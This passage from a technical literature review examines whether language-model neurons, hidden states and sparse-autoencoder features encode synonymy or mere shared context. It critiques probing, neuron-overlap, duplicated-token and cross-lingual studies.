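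The experiment also lacks an upper benchmark, because Cao and colleagues excluded pairs with the same word. Harris's hypothesis concerns all of a word's environments together, but each vector here comes from one occurrence in one sentence. The angles in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggest that two occurrences of "car" would differ too. The scores therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the synonyms and how much from comparing single occurrences in unrelated sentences.

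Cao and colleagues see their results as partial support for the view that models capture relatedness better than similarity, and they give hypernyms and hyponyms as examples of relatedness. This division is questionable, since robins and birds are similar as well as related. The scores instead differ between relations that have a direction and relations that don't.

The choice of layer also matters. The figures above all come from the final layer, which in LLaMA is geared to predicting the next word. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) therefore used layer 20 of the same 32-layer model to get vectors for the words people were reading. Cao and colleagues repeated their probes on four groups of layers in an appendix.

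In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) show that cosines can be misleading in the last layers. They compared pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as a muddy river bank and a bank for depositing money. In three models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B, the two hidden states were farthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer again, while the models' next-word predictions differed most at the end.

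The late hidden states still contained the distinction. When Scott and colleagues moved one of these states from the first sentence into the second, the predictions changed accordingly. A small difference in direction produced very different predictions. A bilinear probe can amplify such small differences, so the problem is less serious for Cao and colleagues than it would be for a study of final-layer cosines.

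The study therefore shows only that a linear method can't reliably use single occurrences of nouns to identify synonyms it has not seen in training, which is a narrower result than Cao and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that a non-linear probe might do better, and that SemCor's texts date from before the 1970s.

### Synonyms and antonyms in newer models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared synonyms with antonyms more directly, and their probe did much better. They took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put both words in the same short prompt, such as "The word happy relates to joyful". They averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and trained a probe to choose among the five classes, again with no words shared between training and test. The table gives the accuracy for each class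 at its best layer, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Synonyms had the lowest accuracy in all three models, but 0.74 is far above chance. The difference from Cao and colleagues' scores is probably due largely to the prompt. When both words are in one text, attention can combine information from them, so the averaged vector can contain something about the pair that neither word's own vector does. The result shows that Llama 3.1 represents a relation between two words in the same text, but not that "happy" and "joyful" have similar hidden states when they occur apart. The scores may also differ because the classes here were equal in size, whereas synonyms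 made up only 7% of Cao and colleagues' data.

The probe could have scored near-perfectly on antonyms even if the model had not learned more than which words share contexts. Antonyms often occur together, so a model that has just read "hot" may give "cold" a relatively high probability, and a probe could use traces of that prediction. WordNet's antonyms also include many pairs that differ by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy", which are easy to recognise from their form.

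Diera and Scherp also measured cosine similarity, without the prompts, and found almost no difference between relations. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the cosines were nearly identical after the input layer, though a slight difference returned in Llama's final layer. They conclude that the models encode relations in specific activations rather than in overall similarity.

The cosines are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Some comparisons are labelled "synonym–antonym". Since one pair of words can't be both, these comparisons seem to be between items from different groups rather than between the two words in a pair. Averages over such comparisons wouldn't show whether "happy" is closer to "joyful" than to "sad".

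The uniformly high values may also come from how the activations were averaged. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged hidden states over all tokens and got cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random ones. A single token near the start of the text had activations so large that they dominated the average. Diera and Scherp averaged in the same way for their probes. If they also did so for their cosines, this could have hidden any difference between synonyms and antonyms.

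Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the first token position and then tested the contrast in the original claim by comparing 12 pairs of synonyms with 12 pairs of words linked by topic or association. None of the pairs had similar spellings. The study used a permutation test for each model and layer to check whether the pairs were more similar than expected by chance, and corrected for the 60 tests.

| Model | Associated pairs | Synonyms |
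|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Significant at all five layers tested | Significant at all five layers tested |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Significant at all five layers tested | Not in the middle layers; just significant in the last |
| FLAN-T5-base | First and last layers only | Not in the middle layers; significant in the last |
| Phi-3-mini | Borderline at layers 8 to 32 | Not significant in the middle layers |

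This appears to contradict the claim that synonyms are closer than words that share contexts. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that in three of the four models, the clustering fits topical and associative co-occurrence better than a general notion of synonymy.

This evidence is weak, however. The study didn't test the two sets of pairs directly against each other, and a difference in significance doesn't establish a difference in similarity. Each set had only 12 pairs, so one or two unusual pairs could determine the result. The study also presented the words outside sentences, so no context indicated which sense of an ambiguous word applied.

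At layer 8 of Phi-3, the synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689, below the chance baseline of 0.805. This suggests a problem with the measurement, because neither shared meaning nor shared context would make synonyms less alike than words paired at random.

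## What neurons and learned features respond to

Most tests on words in sentences compared hidden states, but the original claim is about neurons. Each neuron weights the hidden state differently, so two words with fairly similar hidden states can still activate different neurons. The closest test on neurons is *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, in which Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa asked whether two word occurrences activate neurons more similarly when they are the same word or when they have the same meaning.

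### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two senses from SemCor, a text collection whose words are labeled with their WordNet senses. They paired sentences in four ways, illustrated here with "coach".

| What the pair shares | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Word and sense | coach (vehicle) / coach (vehicle) |
| Word only | coach (vehicle) / coach (trainer) |
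| Meaning only | coach (vehicle) / bus |
| Neither | coach (vehicle) / agreement |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at the last token of the word. They compared the two lists of activations by cosine similarity and by the overlap between the sets of active neurons. They tested nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion.

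On average, neuron activations were most similar when the same word appeared twice in the same sense, followed by the same word in two different senses, then synonyms, then unrelated words. This order held in every model. The outputs of the attention heads followed the same order.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference in a lexical contribution ratio:

ratio = (word only − meaning only) / (word and sense − neither)

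Each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. The ratio is positive if a shared word adds more similarity than a shared meaning, and 0 if they add the same amount. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for synonyms. The difference is 0.041 and the ratio is 0.45, so similarity rises by about 0.09 (0.041 / 0.45) from unrelated words to repeated uses of one word in one sense. The 0.09 is approximate because the published figures are averages over 80 layers, and a ratio of averages is not the same as an average of ratios.

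These figures also give a rough estimate of how much meaning contributes. If the effects of word and meaning add up, the numerator (0.041) is the word effect minus the meaning effect, and the denominator (0.091) is their sum. The word effect is then 0.066 and the meaning effect is 0.025, so a shared word adds about 2.6 times as much similarity as a shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the two effects nearly add up, with a discrepancy below 0.04 in all models, but 0.04 is large compared with a range of 0.09. Allowing for it, the meaning effect could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.045.

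The word's influence is strongest in the early layers. The table shows the ratio for five of the models. It starts with the input vectors, which Ait Hou and Hwa measured as a control.

| Model | Input vectors | First layer | Lowest layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
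| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In GPT-2, a shared word adds about 6.5 times as much similarity as a shared meaning when the ratio is 0.74, but only 1.8 times as much when it has fallen to 0.29, again assuming that the effects are additive. The decline isn't always steady. In LLaMA-2-13B, the ratio falls to 0.26 by layer 10, rises to 0.48 at layer 20 and then falls again. In ELECTRA, a BERT-like model, it more than doubles between the middle of the network and the end. But it stays above zero at every layer of every model, so a shared word always adds more similarity than a shared meaning.

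### What the synonyms were compared with

The study shows that synonyms activate neurons more similarly than unrelated words do, but not that they do so more than words with similar distributions. Its "neither" pairs are random words such as "coach" and "agreement", and it has no group for antonyms or for members of one category, such as "coach" and "bicycle". Similarity in distribution alone could therefore explain the order of the results.

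Even the synonyms' advantage over unrelated words may not come from their meanings, because the sentence around each word also affects the activations. Sentences about buses and sentences about coaches as vehicles are both likely to mention roads and passengers, while sentences about sports coaches mention teams. The synonyms therefore share a topic, which the pairs that share only a word usually don't. Some of the similarity between synonyms could come from this shared topic, which makes it more impressive that the shared word still had the larger effect.

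Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, using GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. A shared word again added more similarity than a shared meaning at every layer, but at a few late layers synonyms were hardly more similar than unrelated words. Only the 20 nouns had sense labels, so some synonyms may have occurred in a different sense, which would lower their similarity.

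The study may also exaggerate the effect of sharing a word. Ait Hou and Hwa required the two senses of each word to be far apart in WordNet, but 251 of the 407 words are verbs, which WordNet divides among many separate hierarchies. Related senses, such as winning a race and winning a prize, can end up in different hierarchies and look unrelated, even though they share some meaning as well as a word. Consistent with this, a change of sense reduced similarity less for verbs than for nouns.

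In Garcia's English results for BERT, two synonyms were usually closer than one word used in two senses. These results seem to conflict with Ait Hou and Hwa's, and related senses may help explain why. Garcia used only words with clearly unrelated meanings and wrote sentences that made the intended sense plain. Garcia also compared hidden states, while Ait Hou and Hwa compared neuron activations.

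### How much comes from the input vector

A word has the same input vector whichever sense it has, so some of the similarity between its two senses must come from that vector. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect on neurons isn't merely inherited in this way, because the ratio for neurons exceeds the ratio for input vectors. But it does so only in the first layer of the six models that read from left to right, and in five of them the difference is about 0.03 or less. In BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio for neurons is lower even in the first layer. In every later layer for which the paper lists a figure, it is lower in all the models.

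One would expect this pattern if the effect came from the input vector and was gradually diluted. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the input vector remains part of the sum that later neurons receive, but its share shrinks as the layers add information from the context. The figures neither rule out nor establish that neurons also strengthen the word's effect. A stronger test would subtract the input vector's contribution before calculating the activations.

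The input vectors also show where some of the similarity between synonyms comes from. If both senses of a word have exactly the same input vector, their cosine is 1, and the ratio simplifies to

ratio = (1 − cosine of synonyms) / (1 − cosine of unrelated words)

GPT-2's ratio of 0.71 means that synonyms are 29% of the way from unrelated to identical before the first layer. In Pythia-12B, they are 11% of the way. These figures are estimates, because some pairs contain different forms of a word, such as a singular and a plural. In theory, training a model to predict the next word should give interchangeable words similar vectors, and the figures fit that expectation.

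### Neurons that distinguish senses

Averaging over thousands of neurons could obscure a few that respond to meaning, so Ait Hou and Hwa looked at neurons one at a time. For each neuron and word, they took the difference between the neuron's average activations for the word's two senses and divided it by the typical variation within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if this ratio was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5.

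Fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2, BERT, ELECTRA or GPT-2-Medium were sense-selective. Some of these may have passed by chance, because each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. If activations are normally distributed, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on sense has about a 1.3% chance of scoring above 2 with five sentences per sense, but only a 0.03% chance with ten.

Ait Hou and Hwa next tested whether a probe could identify the sense from each group of neurons. In GPT-2, it was right 91% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 42% with sense-blind neurons and 69% with random ones. When the probe had to identify the word instead, it was right about 85% of the time with each group. However, they appear to have chosen the neurons using the same sentences on which they tested the probe, which would create part of the gap in identifying senses. The sense-blind neurons'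 score suggests this happened, because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test with 20 words, a probe still identified the sense 84% of the time with sense-blind neurons, compared with 90% with the most selective quarter. Information about sense therefore seems to be spread across many neurons that each show little of it.

Switching off neurons gives some evidence of what they do. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of about 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

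| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for one sense mostly harmed predictions for that sense. The result is clear for sense B but less clear for sense A, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, sense-selective neurons affected predictions only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as the other groups, compared with 3 to 5 times in the small models.

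### Removing the word from the activations

If a few dimensions encode a word's identity, researchers could remove them and see how similar synonyms' activations are without them. Ait Hou and Hwa tried this for 62 words with synonyms. For each word, they subtracted the synonym's average neuron activations from the word's. They then found the directions that accounted for most of the variation among the 62 differences, which they call the lexical identity subspace.

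Pairs that share only the word had a higher cosine than synonyms. Removing 20 of the directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, shrank this gap by 60% in GPT-2 (from 0.119 to 0.047) and by 66% in Pythia-1B (from 0.097 to 0.033). The paper gives the reduction as 37–51%, but those percentages describe the ratio rather than the gap. With 50 directions removed, synonyms became more similar than the two senses of one word.

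The paper states that removing directions made synonyms less similar and the two senses slightly more similar. That can't be right, because both changes would widen the gap. The numbers fit if the signs are reversed, so that removing 20 directions in GPT-2 raises the similarity of synonyms by 0.054.

The method partly guarantees this result, which makes it weaker evidence of a shared meaning beneath the difference in words than it appears. The directions were chosen because words differ from their synonyms along them, so removing them must bring those pairs together. The 62 differences can span at most 62 dimensions, and removing 50 of these eliminates most of what separates each word from its synonym. The experiment would be much stronger if Ait Hou and Hwa had found the directions with some words and tested them on others. It would also need to include antonyms and members of the same category,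 since the same directions may separate "hot" from "cold".

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so the concepts interfere little. On this view, researchers learn little from single neurons and need to recover the directions first. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

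Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for recovering the directions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions out of many:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a learned feature, and the number f that multiplies it is the feature's activation. At any given token, nearly all features have an activation of zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. "Coach" would then activate different features when it means a vehicle than when it means a trainer, and the vehicle sense would share several features with "bus".

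Ait Hou and Hwa tested the first half of this expectation with two SAEs for GPT-2, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. They took the features that were active in more than 30% of a word's sentences in either sense, and measured what share responded about equally to both senses, and so blended them. With the smaller SAE, the share was 32% in the first layer, fell to 18% in layer 8 and rose to 29% in the last. Quadrupling the number of features made little difference. In Pythia-410M, the share was 19–36%.

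Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these features as representing the form of the word, but a feature can respond about equally to both senses of a word for other reasons. Their main example did so for 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active for 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify a particular word form. It may respond to something more general, such as a grammatical role or a word's position. The 18–36% is therefore better read as the share of features that don't separate the senses than as the share that detect words. Some features will also be misclassified because the estimates use only 5 to 15 sentences per sense.

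These counts compare two senses of one word, so they don't measure how many features two synonyms share. A direct test would take pairs of synonyms, antonyms, members of one category and words from one scene, put them in comparable sentences, and count the features each pair shares. It would need to exclude features active for nearly half of all inputs, because any two words will share those.

Researchers can also build sparsity into the language model itself. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (*TopK Language Models*, 2025) trained models in which most layers keep only the 64 largest values in each hidden state and set the rest to zero. The units of these hidden states responded to a narrower range of tokens than those of ordinary models. One unit responded to "work", and raising its value made the model write about power plants and engines.

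Takahashi and colleagues also report that the tokens activating a unit were closer in meaning, but their measure doesn't quite show this. They measured how widely the cosines between the tokens' embeddings were spread, so a narrow spread counts as coherent even if all the cosines are low. A set of unrelated words with cosines close to 0.1 would therefore score better than a set of related words with cosines between 0.4 and 0.8.

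### Expert neurons and human judgements

Another approach starts with a concept and looks for the neurons that detect it. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 400 sentences about each concept, such as "cat", half of them from stories and half from factual descriptions. They added 1,000 sentences about other concepts and scored each neuron on how well its activation separated the two sets. A neuron scores 1 if its activation is higher for every "cat" sentence than for any other sentence, and about 0.29 (400 / 1,400) if its activation is unrelated to the concept. They called neurons that scored above a threshold experts for the concept, and the lowest threshold they used was 0.5. Some experts are in the attention part of each layer, but more are in the feed-forward part.

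Fedzechkina and colleagues measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts they share by the number of neurons that are experts for either. If "cat" had 100 experts and "dog" had 80, with 60 in common, their similarity would be 60 / 120, or 0.5. The researchers compared this measure with human ratings for 1,000 word pairs from MEN, using three sizes of Pythia.

| Model | Correlation of expert overlap with human ratings |
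|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.79 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The correlations are high even for a very small model. But MEN measures relatedness rather than synonymy, so the result shows only that related concepts share expert neurons. The method probably strengthens the effect, because it identifies experts from whole sentences. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. A neuron that detects pets, or any topic that tends to accompany cats, could then become an expert for both. The overlap therefore reflects co-occurrence as well as meaning, and is closer to the contextual similarity that the original claim contrasts with synonymy.

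The comparison with hidden states is also uneven. The experts are based on 400 sentences per concept, while each hidden state represents a single word and comes from the final layer, where word meaning is hard to read. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that these hidden states had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the ratings, which they describe as evidence that neurons match human judgements better than embeddings do. Averaging hidden states from a middle layer over the same 400 sentences would make the comparison fair.

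Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the experts for ten categories with the experts for four members of each. In Pythia-12B, 42% of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". Across the ten categories, the figure ranged from 32% to 76%, but it was below 15% when they paired a category with another category's members. Two members of a category generally shared more experts with each other than either did with the category's name. For example, "motorcycle" shared more experts with "bicycle" than with "vehicle".

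Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that two members of a category may appear in more similar contexts than a member and the category's name do. This would also fit Periti and colleagues' finding that the hidden states of nouns were closer to those of their antonyms than to those of more general words.

The overlaps began to match human ratings early in training, at around step 4,000 of 143,000, but the set of experts for a given concept kept changing substantially until about step 36,000. The model therefore learned which concepts should share neurons before the neurons assigned to each concept stabilized. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that this early match, and the good results of the smallest model, could mean that the test is too easy to separate good models from poor ones.

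### Tokens with equal activations on one neuron

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), the group that made the original claim about synonyms, asked in *Neuropsychology of AI* whether two tokens that activate a neuron to nearly the same degree are close in meaning. They examined the 6,400 neurons in each of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, they ranked the 100 tokens with the highest average activations and calculated the cosine between the input vectors of each token and the next one in the ranking.

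The cosines averaged 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. They were no higher for tokens whose activations matched to two decimal places. On one neuron, the neighbours included "tobacco" and "Croatia", as well as "Denmark" and "vanilla". Pichat and colleagues conclude that closeness in activation and closeness in meaning are largely independent, and suggest that each neuron combines several categories.

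In their later study, *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) found a weak relationship between activation and cosine similarity at the top of the activation range. In the first layer, the average cosine rose from 0.35 among the least active quarter of the 100 tokens to 0.39 among the most active quarter. They also divided each neuron's tokens into five groups by meaning. Activation differed significantly between the groups for 21% of the neurons tested in the first layer and 31% in the second, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

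These findings only appear to contradict Pichat and colleagues' sentence about synonyms, because the two concern different questions. Closeness on one neuron depends on only two numbers, one activation for each word, whereas the claim about synonyms is best understood as a comparison across many neurons. "Denmark" and "vanilla" could have equal activations on one neuron and differ on most of the other 6,399.

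Pichat and colleagues call 0.38 low because it is below 0.5, but they report no average for random pairs of tokens. If random pairs averaged 0.2, then 0.38 would indicate that neighbours are quite similar. The same pairs averaged 0.57, 0.54 and 0.53 in three separate embedding models, all above the threshold. Pichat and colleagues regard GPT-2 XL's own vectors as more reliable because the tokens come from that model, but whether the similarity counts as low depends on which vectors are used.

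Input vectors also reflect the contexts in which words appear, so "Denmark" and "Switzerland" should have similar vectors although they are not synonyms. Nor can these vectors show which sense of a word a neuron responded to. Pichat and colleagues accept that their measure reflects only one of many possible views of meaning, and suggest using the vectors that each layer receives. They studied only the first two layers, where the word itself has the most influence in Ait Hou and Hwa's data, so their results may not hold for deeper layers.

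### Is the neuron the right unit?

Several studies in 2026 challenged the view that neurons are too tangled to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

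Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes such mixed responses in the model's later layers to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends the argument to language models, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) serve one main function.

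In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a language model needs. They used a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and setting the others to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that these figures come from a single model and measured 23 others with the same limit on the error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

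In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it.

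None of these studies compares synonyms, and a neuron that responds to one clear thing may still respond differently to synonyms. The "John" neuron responds to a word, and the two facts it connects have nothing else in common. Ait Hou and Hwa similarly argue that some apparent superposition is a response to a shared word. Their correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2, so shared words explain only part of the apparent superposition. If most neurons turn out to be interpretable, the answer for synonyms will depend on how many detect meanings rather than words.

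The debate also affects how to measure overlap. When Ait Hou and Hwa compared sets of active neurons, they counted a neuron as active if its activation was larger in size than the median for that sentence. Half of all neurons are then active in every sentence, and two random sets would share about a third of their combined neurons (0.25 / 0.75). If a model can predict almost as well with 8% to 38% of its neurons, many of those counted have little effect on the output. Cosine similarity is less affected by this problem because it gives more weight to large activations. But if two words activated different neurons that add nearly the same thing to the hidden state, neither measure would show what the words have in common.

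## Artificial synonyms and translations

Real synonyms differ in frequency, register and secondary senses, and nobody knows exactly how closely their contexts match. Researchers can get around these problems by inventing words that are interchangeable by design, or by comparing translations such as "dog" and "chien", which mean the same thing but rarely occur in the same sentence or near the same words.

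### Two copies of every token

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) created perfect synonyms by duplicating all 16,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. Each time a token occurred in the training text, they chose one of its two copies at random. The two copies of "dog" therefore occurred about equally often, in the same contexts and with the same meaning. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on 1.2 billion tokens of books.

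After training, the input vectors of the two copies had an average cosine of about 0.8. Both vectors started as random numbers, so the similarity came from training. The cosine was higher for frequent tokens, and in runs with unequal odds it depended mainly on how often the rarer copy occurred. In theory, an ideal next-word predictor could give both copies the same vector without predicting any worse, because they are interchangeable. The cosine probably stays below 1 because rare tokens get too few updates. If so, a pair like "camel" and "dromedary" would have a fairly low cosine in this model even if they were perfect synonyms.

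Word2vec aligned the copies even more strongly when Schäfer and colleagues trained it on the same text. Since word2vec learns only which words occur near each other, shared contexts are enough to align the copies.

Duplication also made the model worse at predicting text. The table gives perplexities (lower is better). For the duplicated vocabulary, Schäfer and colleagues added the probabilities of the two copies, so the model wasn't penalized for failing to guess which copy had been randomly chosen.

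| Vocabulary and amount of training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original, all of the text | 21.9 |
| Original, 85% of the text | 22.6 |
| Duplicated, all of the text | 22.7 |
| Original, 50% of the text | 25.3 |

A model that learned about each copy separately would see each one only half as often, and might do about as badly as a model trained on half the text. The actual model did much better, so what it learned about one copy mostly helped with the other. But the transfer was incomplete, and the model needed about 17% more text to match the original. A model about three times as large lost a similar amount.

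Schäfer and colleagues then trained the model further on GLUE, a collection of language-comprehension tasks, using only one copy of each token and keeping the input vectors fixed. The model scored 0.71 both with the copies used in this training and with the other copies, compared with 0.72 for a model with the original vocabulary. The later layers thus applied what they had learned about one copy to the other, even though the input vectors were not identical. This suggests that the copies also have similar hidden states, but Schäfer and colleagues compared only input vectors, not hidden states or neuron activations.

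### Why merging "now" and "Now" did harm

Ordinary vocabularies contain many near-duplicates, such as "now" and "Now", "individual" and "individuals", or the same letters with and without a space in front. In the large models that Schäfer and colleagues checked, merging such tokens would shrink the vocabulary by 35% to 46%. Merging them made a model worse, though it should have improved the model slightly if near-duplicates were as interchangeable as the artificial copies.

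| Tokens merged | Perplexity when separate | Perplexity when merged |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a space | 21.80 | 22.14 |
| Capitalised and lower-case | 21.50 | 21.87 |
| Singular and plural | 21.56 | 21.82 |
| All three kinds | 20.99 | 22.08 |

Merging any one kind did about as much harm as removing 5% to 10% of the training text, and merging all three did more harm than removing 10%. Merging removed information that helps predict the next word. A capital letter on "Now" usually marks the start of a sentence, and "he" can be either a pronoun or part of "breathe". When Schäfer and colleagues added a vector marking which form had been in the text, the model predicted about as well with any one kind of merger as it had without merging, but it still gained nothing from sharing vectors.

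The near-duplicates' input vectors had cosines of about 0.4, half that of the artificial copies. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates differ noticeably in meaning. Singulars and plurals do, but "now" and "Now" differ mainly in where they occur. Their low cosine therefore suggests that input vectors reflect where words occur more than what they mean. Rarity may also lower the cosine, because "Now" is rarer than "now" and even the artificial copies were less similar when they were rare.

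### Synonyms with equal and unequal distributions

Duplicated tokens share both meaning and distribution, so they can't show which of the two makes their vectors similar. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) kept the meaning the same and changed the distribution. They trained networks to carry out commands in an artificial language. For example, "repeat A B C" should produce "A B C A B C", and "swap F G H", which exchanges the first and last letters, should produce "H G F". The meaning of a command word is what it does to the letters, and the networks learned it from examples paired with the correct output.

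Hupkes and colleagues gave each of four command words a synonym and tested two conditions. With equal distributions, the new word replaced the old one in a random half of its occurrences, so each appeared in about 19% of the training examples. With unequal distributions, the new word appeared in only 0.1% of the examples, all of them commands that contained no other command word.

The table shows the average cosine between the input vectors of a command word and its synonym, and how often a network gave the same output when one word replaced the other.

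| Network | Cosine, equal distributions | Cosine, unequal distributions | Cosine with other command words | Same output, equal | Same output, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 98% | 90% |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 95% | 58% |
| LSTM (reads one token at a time) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 80% | 60% |

In the transformer and the convolutional network, the synonyms' vectors were much less similar when their distributions differed, although their meanings were the same. This supports the view that similarity depends mainly on distribution, but the new word also became about 190 times rarer, and rarity alone makes vectors less similar. A cleaner test would restrict the new word to simple commands while keeping it as frequent as in the first condition.

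Meaning had some effect too. Even with unequal distributions, synonyms were far closer to each other than to other command words. But these networks were trained on the correct output for every command, which is a more direct signal of meaning than a language model gets from text.

The transformer's 90% also overstates how well it treated the synonyms as equivalent, because a network that had learned each word separately would still give the same output for both whenever it got both right. Mistakes are a better test, since a network that treats two words as the same should make the same mistakes with both. Among the pairs with at least one wrong output, the transformer's two outputs matched 34% of the time, the LSTM's 14% and the convolutional network's 9%. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that none of the networks treated the words as true synonyms in this condition.

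### Translations in the middle layers

Translations are another way to separate meaning from context. "Dog" occurs near "bark" and "leash", while "chien" occurs near "aboyer" and "laisse". The two words share few neighbours apart from names, numerals and the occasional borrowed word, so the cosine similarity between their counts of neighbouring words would be close to 0. If a multilingual model gives them similar activations, the reason can't simply be that they occur near the same words.

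Most studies compare whole sentences rather than single words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the hidden states at the last token of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In four models, including Llama 3 and the multilingual BLOOM, translations had a higher cosine similarity than the average for sentences that don't match, most clearly in the middle layers.

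Wu and colleagues also applied Llama 3's output vectors to its intermediate hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word each state was closest to predicting. On Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead led to intermediate states closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no dominant language, but it still represented translations similarly.

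In a further test, the hidden states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. The two expressions share no numbers, so the similarity seems to come from their meaning. Part of it could instead come from the size of the numbers, which tends to be similar in sums with the same value.

Cosines between translations need a careful baseline. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish. In the middle layers, cosines rose both for translations and for random pairs of sentences. Even an untrained model gave translations clearly higher cosines than random pairs, perhaps because translated sentences contain the same names.

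Leino and Tiedemann therefore used a second measure, based on finding linear combinations of the numbers in one set of vectors that correlate with combinations in the other. It can reveal a shared arrangement even if one language's vectors are a rotated or stretched version of the other's. The score peaked at about 0.7 and stayed near that level through the middle layers, well above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs. This result supports the claim that the two languages share structure more strongly than the claim that a Finnish word and its English translation have a high cosine.

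### Neurons and features across languages

Leino and Tiedemann also tested how well each neuron's activation could distinguish English from Finnish sentences. In layers 14 and 15 of 24, close to 60% of neurons barely distinguished the languages, and the most language-specific neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers. A neuron whose activation doesn't distinguish the languages doesn't necessarily respond to meaning, because one that responded to commas or sentence length would also count as shared.

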